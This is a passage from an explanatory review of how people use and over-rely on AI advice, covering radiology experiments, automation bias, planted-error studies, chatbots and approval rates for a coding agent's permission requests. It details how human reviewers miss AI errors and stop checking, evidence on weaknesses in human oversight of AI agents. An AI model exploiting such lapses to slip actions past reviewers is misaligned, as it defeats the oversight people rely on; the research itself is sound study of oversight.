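Signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's score as separate from the evidence the reader has already seen, is more dangerous because it leads her towards the wrong estimate and sometimes moves her in the wrong direction. The two main findings were present in 14.7% of cases. Suppose the AI gives a patient a 30% chance of having one of them, and that its scores are calibrated. Taken alone, the score is evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, because 30% is well above the base rate. But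 suppose the reader has seen an obvious cloudy patch and already thinks the chance is 50%. The AI usually gives scans that look this bad a higher score, so 30% suggests that the patch may be harmless. If the correct ratio is 0.6, she should lower her estimate to about 38%. If she treats the score as separate evidence, she raises it to 56% with the estimated weights, and would raise it to 71% with full trust in the AI.

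Readers in the experiment seem to have made this mistake. On average, their probabilities rose when they saw AI scores between 20% and 60%, where combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how ignoring the overlap would distort the AI's evidence:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in error with the AI | Change if readers combined evidence correctly |
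|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence points the right way and is not overstated | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Evidence points the right way but is overstated | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Evidence points the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The large gain in a quarter of the readings and the smaller losses in the rest almost exactly cancel out, so the average barely moved. The fitted model predicts the direction of the change in all three rows but greatly underestimates some of the sizes. For the first row, it predicts an improvement of 1.8 points, but the actual improvement was 9.5.

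The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Readers may use the probability scale differently, so that one reader's "20%" is another's "10%". When the researchers replaced the unaided reports with calibrated ones, the estimates changed to *b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64, which means that readers gave both sources too little weight but hardly favoured their own. The reader in the first example would then report about 61%, which is too high rather than too low. The version of the model in which readers ignore the overlap still fitted best by a wide margin, although every version fitted less well than before.

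### What the study recommends

Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing most cases between the AI alone and radiologists who don't see its output, rather than advising radiologists to trust the AI more. Few cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it.

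This recommendation depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help. In an interview in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), co-author Alex Moehring suggests two ways to help them do this. One is to train people to reason better about probabilities and to combine several pieces of information. The other is to train the AI to focus on information the radiologist isn't already using, so that its prediction is separate evidence. Developers would then aim for the tool that is most useful to a person, which may not be the most accurate on its own.

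Moehring also compares the radiologists with fact-checkers in a related experiment, who sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Both groups responded too little to the AI. The fact-checkers did so mostly because they overrated their own information, whereas Moehring says the radiologists judged their own information about right and neglected the AI's. If so, fact-checkers need to learn how often they are wrong, while radiologists need to learn how much the AI's prediction adds. This contrast is less certain given the estimates from calibrated reports, which suggest that radiologists misjudged both sources by similar amounts.

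### Which readers gain from the AI

On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. A hospital that could tell in advance who would benefit could give the AI only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to predict this for 140 of the participants across 15 findings. With the AI, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 1.3. These changes are large given that unaided errors ranged only from about 6 to 14 points.

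Years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from using the AI. Unaided skill didn't reliably predict it either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another, because using the same patients for both can exaggerate how much weaker radiologists gain. If a radiologist has bad luck on her unaided cases, she looks less skilled than she is, and when her luck returns to normal on the readings with AI, the AI appears to have helped her. When the researchers used the same patients for both measurements, they found a strong link between low skill and large gains, but it was no longer statistically significant once they separated the patients. The AI's accuracy on a case did matter, and its largest errors made readings much worse.

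Radiologists who know how accurate they are may gain more from AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) used data from all 227 radiologists and compared each one's average confidence with how often she was right. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose gap was one standard deviation smaller gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI. That is as large as the average gain, from 90.1% to 90.6% accuracy. Among radiologists with similar gaps, the less accurate ones gained more. Martin found an average gain where Agarwal and colleagues found none, partly because he counted how often readers were on the right side of 50%, across 15 findings instead of two.

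This may be because someone who knows how often she is wrong is better at judging when to defer to the AI. The result is fragile, however. The link between a smaller gap and a larger gain was not statistically significant among the 159 radiologists who saw each patient only once, or when Martin used a finer measure of calibration. The link is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching radiologists about their own accuracy would make them better at using the AI. For now, it seems more practical to follow Yu and colleagues' suggestion and test each radiologist with the AI on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it.

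### Would a better AI solve the problem?

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that radiologists would do better with a more accurate system than CheXpert, which dates from 2019. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their evidence is independent, flags from both mean an 83% chance. But if the AI has only reprocessed what the doctor already saw, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the flags as independent will be far too confident.

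Their main model has a person and an AI estimating some quantity from clues in a shared pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She knows how accurate the AI is but treats its clues as entirely new. Her expected squared error is then:

*1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A*

*P*, *H* and *A* measure how much information comes from background knowledge, from the person and from the AI. The first term is the error she would have if the AI's clues really were all new, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The person alone has an error of 1/(P + H), and the AI alone has an error of 1/(P + A). With *P* and *H* both set to 1 and an overlap of 70%, the errors are:

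| AI's information (A) | Person alone | Person with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.714 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.470 | 0.435 |

A weak AI makes a person's decisions worse. If the AI has information as good as hers, the two together do better than either alone. If its information is 30% better than hers, it still improves her decisions, but the AI alone does better than the pair.

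The amount of overlap determines which of these stages occur. Even a weak AI helps the person when less than half of its information overlaps with hers, but when more than half does, the AI does harm until it reaches a certain quality. With the numbers in the table, once the overlap exceeds 75%, the pair never outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, however good the AI is. Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, if it keeps drawing on the same sources. A better model trained on the same kinds of images could then be more accurate without its evidence overlapping any less with the radiologist's. Like Moehring, they suggest training AI to predict what people miss.

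This theory has no supporting data yet, and unlike the radiologists, the imagined person gives the AI's information full weight. The radiologists' automation neglect limits the damage from double counting, but it also wastes some of the information a better AI could provide.

Studies of other AI systems have found mixed results on whether AI help improves readers' performance, though they don't measure how much weight readers give the AI. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of 3D mammography, found no significant improvement from AI help for junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that performance with AI help varied with the type of scan, and that junior clinicians remained less accurate than senior ones after adjusting for scan type.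 Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which AI help cut reading time by 27% and raised sensitivity by 12%. But readers can raise their sensitivity just by flagging more patients, so that figure alone doesn't show that they became more accurate overall.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied how radiologists used an AI that detects pulmonary embolism in actual patient care. The radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases when it found no clot and in 84% when it found one. Even after five years of use, some rejected half of the clots it flagged while others accepted nearly all of them. The system reports whether it has detected a clot but not how likely one is, so radiologists can't tell a near-certain finding from a borderline one. In the chest X-ray experiment, that difference separated many of the cases where AI help was useful from those where it did harm.

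Agreement rates alone can't show whether the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but the hospital also recorded how often each one inspected the AI's alerts by moving the cursor over them. Those who inspected about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's flags. Agreement was only 81% both among those who seldom inspected the alerts (8% of them) and among those who inspected the most (45%).

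## Overreliance, automation bias and rubber-stamping

The radiologists who seldom inspected the AI's alerts still agreed with most of its flags. They may have spotted the clots themselves, or they may have signed whatever the AI reported. People often use the terms overreliance, automation bias and rubber-stamping interchangeably when reviewers sign whatever they get.

Someone overrelies on an AI in a particular case when she follows an error she could have recognised. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behaviour, distinct from trust. One of their examples is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to do otherwise. People can overrely because they trust an AI too much or because they want to save time, so even someone who distrusts an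 AI can overrely on it.

Automation bias is a tendency, so it can be seen only over many cases. A radiologist who normally looks for her own evidence may overrely on the AI for one scan at the end of a long shift. Another may accept everything the AI reports all day without overrelying on it, because the AI happens to be right every time.

A review process is a rubber stamp if it would approve an output even if the output were wrong. A process can therefore be a rubber stamp even if every output so far has been correct. If a hospital allows five seconds per report, its review will be a rubber stamp however careful or skilled the reviewer is.

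Researchers don't always distinguish automation bias from mistakes people would have made without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of trainee radiologists, counts any single answer that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

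The idea that people can rely on machines too much (misuse) or too little (disuse) goes back to research on cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate tasks without regard for the effects on the people left to do whatever the machine doesn't. They argued that abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. On this view, a manager who sets up an impossible review is at least partly responsible when the reviewer stops reading.

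Misuse leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong prompt from the machine, and an omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

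Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer that prompted them when the map or gauges required a response. Across 100 events, the computer failed to give a needed prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers had warned the students that the computer could be wrong and told them that the gauges were always right.

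| | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the computer was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the computer did better overall than those without it, giving about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the computer handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Only one of the students with the computer followed none of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

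They did this even though they didn't think the computer was infallible. On average they guessed it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Professional pilots also acted against their own stated beliefs in a simulator test described in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Nearly all of them shut down an engine when the warning system falsely reported a fire. Afterwards they said that this message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

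Omission errors seem harder to prevent. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that two-person crews made as many errors of each kind as people working alone. A likely reason is that a wrong prompt directs attention to something the person can check, whereas a problem the AI misses could be anywhere. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest scans, a radiologist who rechecks the AI's flags will find a false alarm more than half the time. To find the 12 clots the AI missed, she has to read all 786 unflagged scans, or about 65 for each clot, which is most of the work she would have done without the AI.

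### Why people stop checking

According to Aviation Today, Skitka's team proposed that automation bias arises because people prefer the path of least effort, slack off when they share a task, feel less responsible for a shared result, and defer to a machine that seems to have authority. Effort is the easiest of these causes to analyse, because the effort of a check can be weighed against its benefit.

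Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, a check catches a share *c* of its errors, and each uncaught error does harm *H*. The average benefit of a check is then *e × c × H*, and checking is worth it only if this exceeds the cost of the check. Say a check takes 3 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and an uncaught error costs as much as 100 minutes of work. Checking then pays only while the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time:

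| AI's error rate | Average benefit of a check | Is it worth 3 minutes? | Errors that get through per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 minutes | Yes | 40 |
| 6% | 3.6 minutes | Yes | 24 |
| 4% | 2.4 minutes | No | 40 |
| 1% | 0.6 minutes | No | 10 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 6% to 4%, the number of errors that get through rises from 24 to 40 because the reviewer stops checking. Stopping is reasonable under the values assumed here, since the time saved is worth more than the harm from the extra errors. But the reviewer spends the three minutes, and the error usually harms someone else. If she counts her own time in full and the patient's harm only in part, she will stop checking long before the patient would want her to. The formula also assumes that she knows the error rate. In practice she learns it from experience, and when the AI is very accurate, most of her checks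 find nothing.

Rare errors are also harder to recognise when she does check. Suppose an odd-looking feature appears in 45% of the AI's wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, half of the outputs with this feature are wrong, so she should look closely at every one. If it is wrong in only 1% of cases, about 8% of them are wrong, and she will investigate roughly eleven correct outputs for each error she finds. The feature is as informative as before, but a reviewer who learns from experience will come to ignore it. She also sees fewer examples of the AI's errors.

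Her own skill may fade as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. When working without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Something else may have changed over those six months, so this is only an early sign that using an AI erodes the skill needed to check it.

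As AI takes on more of the job, each check can also take more effort. Sánchez points out that a doctor can easily check a flag on a mammogram by looking at the flagged spot, but checking a fluently written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This could explain what happened in a trial where 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the doctors couldn't tell when its advice was good, they had little way of benefiting from it. The trial didn't test this explanation, and the scores would have been the same if the doctors were simply attached to their first diagnosis.

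Deadlines and quotas make these problems worse. A reviewer with 160 outputs to get through in an eight-hour shift has three minutes for each. If a faster AI doubles the number of outputs and the employer hires nobody, she has 90 seconds for a check that needs three minutes. Approving usually takes a click, while rejecting means finding the right answer and perhaps explaining the delay. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that in workplaces with productivity targets, relying on the machine becomes rational, both mentally and socially. Employers often buy AI to save time, and spending that time on review becomes harder to justify as the AI improves.

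### What happens when researchers plant errors

To test whether people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers can insert some deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast scans. Each mammogram came with a rating that was supposedly from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which made the system seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

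| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct across the 40 scans (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

This result and that of Agarwal and colleagues can both be true, although they look like opposites. Agarwal's team measured how far radiologists moved towards the AI across all cases, while the striking figures here come only from cases where the advice was wrong. Anyone who gives advice any weight will do worse when it is wrong. In the earlier example, a reader who gave the AI too little weight still moved from 20% to 34% after a high score. If the patient was healthy, that move made the reader's estimate less accurate, and a reader who combined the evidence perfectly would have been even further off, at 43%. So a fall in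 accuracy on planted errors does not by itself show that people give the AI too much weight.

The less experienced readers both accepted wrong suggestions and rejected right ones. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 scans, or 70%, which is higher than the estimated accuracy of every group except the very experienced. Inexperienced readers corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and replaced about a fifth of the right ones with wrong ratings, so there is little sign that they could tell them apart. They may have noticed more errors than they corrected, since a reader who rejects a wrong rating can still choose another wrong one. Telling these readers to trust the AI less would probably have made them change more of its correct ratings to wrong ones.

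The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The study also had no group without AI suggestions, so the gap between right and wrong advice includes the help people got from the right advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared the same nine readers with and without AI as they looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. With three readers at each level, the exact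 numbers mean little, but experience again protected people.

Those were all commission errors. Sánchez describes a study of omission errors in which ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This study is also small and has an unusually high number of errors, but the readers' unaided results show that they could recognise many of the cancers they missed when using the AI.

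Training doctors about AI doesn't fully protect them from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of them, chosen at random, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

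Physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases may have been about twice as large. But all the physicians had access to AI and had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none or whether the course helped.

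Some overreliance may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If people defer to experts of any kind, warnings about AI in particular may not address the cause.

### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

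The best-known 2026 work on people following wrong chatbot answers is Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania. Shaw and Nave coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which people hand over a specific task, such as a sum to a calculator, but stay in charge of the reasoning.

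They used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious answer that is wrong. In the most famous, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some questions and the obvious wrong one on others.

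People asked the chatbot about just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Those working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

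The 79.8% figure exaggerates how often the chatbot changed people's minds. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Someone who had already chosen the same wrong answer before seeing the chatbot's would still count as having surrendered. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. It was 14 points across all questions, or about 27 points on the questions where people consulted the chatbot, assuming it had no effect on the others.

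A less obvious problem is that people had some reason to rely on this chatbot. It was right about half the time, slightly better than people managed alone, and people with access to it averaged about 51% across its right and wrong answers. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) accepts that deferring may be entirely rational when an AI is more accurate than a person at a well-defined task.

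A later study tried to rule out this defence by asking questions that its AI model usually got wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people got 9% right with the AI and 27% without it. Paying them for accuracy raised their score with the AI only to 16%. Some participants who would have answered correctly on their own gave wrong answers after asking the AI. This reliance was clearly harmful, though people used to chatbots being right might reasonably have expected this one to be right too.

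Shaw and Nave had more success when they combined payment with feedback. Some of the 450 people in their experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they had got it right, which is quicker feedback than most jobs provide. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither payment nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

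A limit of 30 seconds per question did not make people follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit), but it left them worse at finding the right answer themselves. People who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time across all three experiments, but only 6.2% of the time under time pressure. A hurried reviewer may still suspect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

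It is unclear how much these results apply to experts. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which an AI's explanations improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. The physicians in Pakistan were less resistant, so expertise may protect people only on tasks where they can quickly see for themselves that the AI is wrong.

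These experiments all measure what happens when the AI errs, but a tool that rarely errs can still do a lot of good. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes a study of 40 clinicians looking for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. By that estimate, automation bias caused errors in fewer than 2 of every 100 readings, while total errors fell by nearly three-quarters.

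### Approval at volume

Some of the clearest figures on routine approval come from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user for permission before taking actions such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work.

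The contrast suggests that people push back when they have something worth reading. A plan describes what the agent is about to do, and the user has probably thought about what she wants. Permission requests can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work, and most are for harmless commands. But a user may reject a plan without finding an error in it, just because she prefers a different approach.

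Anthropic also ran a planted-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. People may stop reading after a long run of harmless requests, which would explain the decline. Some of the decline could also occur because testers who click through without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner.

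Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in making human review look bad. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people might be more careful with their own projects. Even so, the testers let through about six out of seven dangerous commands, and the 97% approval rate among real users gives little reason to think they read much more carefully.

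Similar figures for government decisions are hard to find, although several US states are requiring human review for public-sector AI. Spatola warns that officials with productivity targets will drift into accepting AI output routinely, and cites his own experiments. In them, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think. When the systems that gave direct answers later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors. These results make rubber-stamping in benefit offices plausible, but the experiments didn't measure how often it happens there.

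### Does a 98% approval rate show rubber-stamping?

High approval rates make good headlines, but a reviewer should approve most of what a good AI produces. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 980 are right and 20 are wrong. These three reviewers all approve 98% of them:

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every error | 20 | 0 |
| Recognises half of the errors and raises some false alarms | 10 | 10 |
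| Rejects one output in 50 at random, without reading | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average |

A perfect reviewer and a worthless one can have the same approval rate. The rate shows that a reviewer missed errors only when it is higher than the AI's accuracy. If an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who approves 99.5% of the outputs has rejected five, so she has caught at most a quarter of the errors. In general, the share of errors caught can't exceed the rejection rate divided by the AI's error rate. When both rates are 2%, that limit is 100%, and the reviewer could have caught none of the errors, all of them, or any number in between.

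The same goes for the 97% of permission requests that Claude Code's users approve. If fewer than 3% of the requests were dangerous, users could approve 97% and still refuse every dangerous one. The planted command is much stronger evidence, because it shows what people do with a request they should refuse.

A reviewer who catches few of the AI's errors may still be careful. She might spend half an hour on each output, look for her own evidence, and approve the wrong ones anyway because she can't tell them from the right ones. This isn't automation bias or overreliance, because she couldn't have recognised the errors. But her review is still a rubber stamp, and asking her to try harder won't change that.

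## How to tell which diagnosis fits

Override rates, like approval rates, don't show whether people were right to override the AI. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right in two-thirds of cases and people follow it in two-thirds of cases. Depending on which answers they override, they could be right every time or only one time in three.

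To tell which diagnosis fits, researchers need to know whether the AI was right in each case and what the person would have decided without it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. The simplest measure is how often people do each. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this gives people credit for agreeing with the AI by coincidence. If a radiologist sees a clot and the AI then flags it, her report matches the AI's, but she may not have relied on it. Coincidence also inflated the 79.8% figure for people following a chatbot's wrong answers.

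Schemmer's team therefore has people decide first, then see the advice, then revise their decision if they want to. Only cases where the first decision and the advice differ count towards the two measures:

*Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right*

*Relative self-reliance (RSR) = the share of cases in which the person keeps the first answer, when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong*

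They tried this on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
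| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who saw only the verdict switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of cases when it was right (the RAIR) and 28.1% when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their own answer whatever the AI told them. That probably explains their RSR of 71.9%, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Someone who ignores all advice has an RSR of 100% and an RAIR of 0%, and someone who always switches has the reverse. The two add up to about 100% for anyone who can't tell right advice from wrong. They add up to 101% in the first column and 108% in the second, so the highlights may have helped a little.

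Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the simpler rates, ten used Schemmer's approach, and two assessed whether the AI's influence had made each decision better or worse. Eight of the 22 also reported simple agreement rates. Twenty tested novices and seven used a simulated AI, so the measures have rarely been used on experts working with real systems.

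Some researchers also disagree about whether always following a better AI can be appropriate. Raees and Papangelis think it can't, even if it leads to better decisions, because the person is merely complying. Schemmer's team counts reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. Someone who always defers can't pass that test, since the pair is then exactly as accurate as the AI. But the team accepts in the same paper that if people can't detect a pattern in the AI's errors, always following the better performer gives the best results. A person can therefore fall short of appropriate reliance while making the best decisions available to her, so falling short isn't evidence that she did anything wrong.

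### Telling good advice from bad, and being willing to take it

People can fall short because they can't tell right advice from wrong or because they are too willing or too reluctant to take advice of any kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures these separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases where the AI contradicts a person's first answer. If *H* is the share of right advice the person follows and *F* is the share of wrong advice, then:

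*discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

Here, *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means the person can't tell right advice from wrong. She tends to reject advice if *c* is positive and to accept it if *c* is negative.

Berger and colleagues analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When the AI contradicted them, people followed it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a *d′* of about 0.43, which means people were weak at telling right advice from wrong, and a *c* of about 0.63, which means they were clearly reluctant to change their minds.

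In every 100 cases, the AI contradicted people and was right in about 21, and contradicted them and was wrong in about 13. It is possible to work out how people with the same discrimination would have done on those 34 disagreements if they had been more willing to follow:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | 34% | 20% | 17.5 |
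| Same discrimination, no bias | 58% | 42% | 19.9 |
| Same discrimination, best bias for accuracy | 91% | 82% | 21.5 |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 100% | 21.0 |

When people are this poor at telling the AI's right advice from its wrong advice, the most accurate policy is to follow the AI almost every time. Keeping a few overrides adds only half a correct decision per 100 cases compared with always following it. If accuracy were all that mattered, telling these people to follow the AI more would be good advice, but it would also make them accept about four times as much of the wrong advice.

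Berger's team attributes much of the problem to poor discrimination, but another of its results suggests that reluctance lowered accuracy more. The researchers calculated what would happen if a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. This person would side with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. That discrimination is hardly better than before (a *d′* of about 0.48), but the second person has no earlier answer to give up, and the result is about 21 right decisions instead of 17.5. These averages combine very different tasks, though, and the right diagnosis varied between them. On fake hotel reviews, where the AI was 87% accurate and people 51%, following the AI more would have helped a great deal. On book reviews, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (88% against 84%) and had almost no bias, so they needed better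 discrimination.

Measuring both also shows whether an attempt to improve people's use of AI has worked. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations led to higher RAIR than feature-based ones but lower RSR than no explanation, which looks more like greater willingness to follow the AI than better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them. That difference was not statistically significant, and the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

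Information about where the AI tends to fail seems more useful. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to guess whether others earned more than $80,000, most of them with help from an AI that was 80% accurate. People who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar individuals were better at judging when to trust it. For half of the AI's errors, the researchers deliberately made this information misleading, so that the AI looked unusually reliable. They measured how often people followed the AI on those errors separately from how often they followed it on errors where it looked doubtful. Someone who relies entirely on the confidence figure could do well on the doubtful errors and miss all the others.

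### When overriding a better AI pays

Whether a reviewer improves on the AI depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false override rate, which is the share of the AI's correct outputs that she wrongly changes. She keeps *p*(1 − *f*) of the right answers and adds (1 − *p*)*r* by correcting errors, so the final accuracy is:

*p + (1 − p)r − pf*

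Her review beats leaving the AI alone only if *(1 − p)r* is greater than *pf*, which means that:

*r/f > p/(1 − p)*

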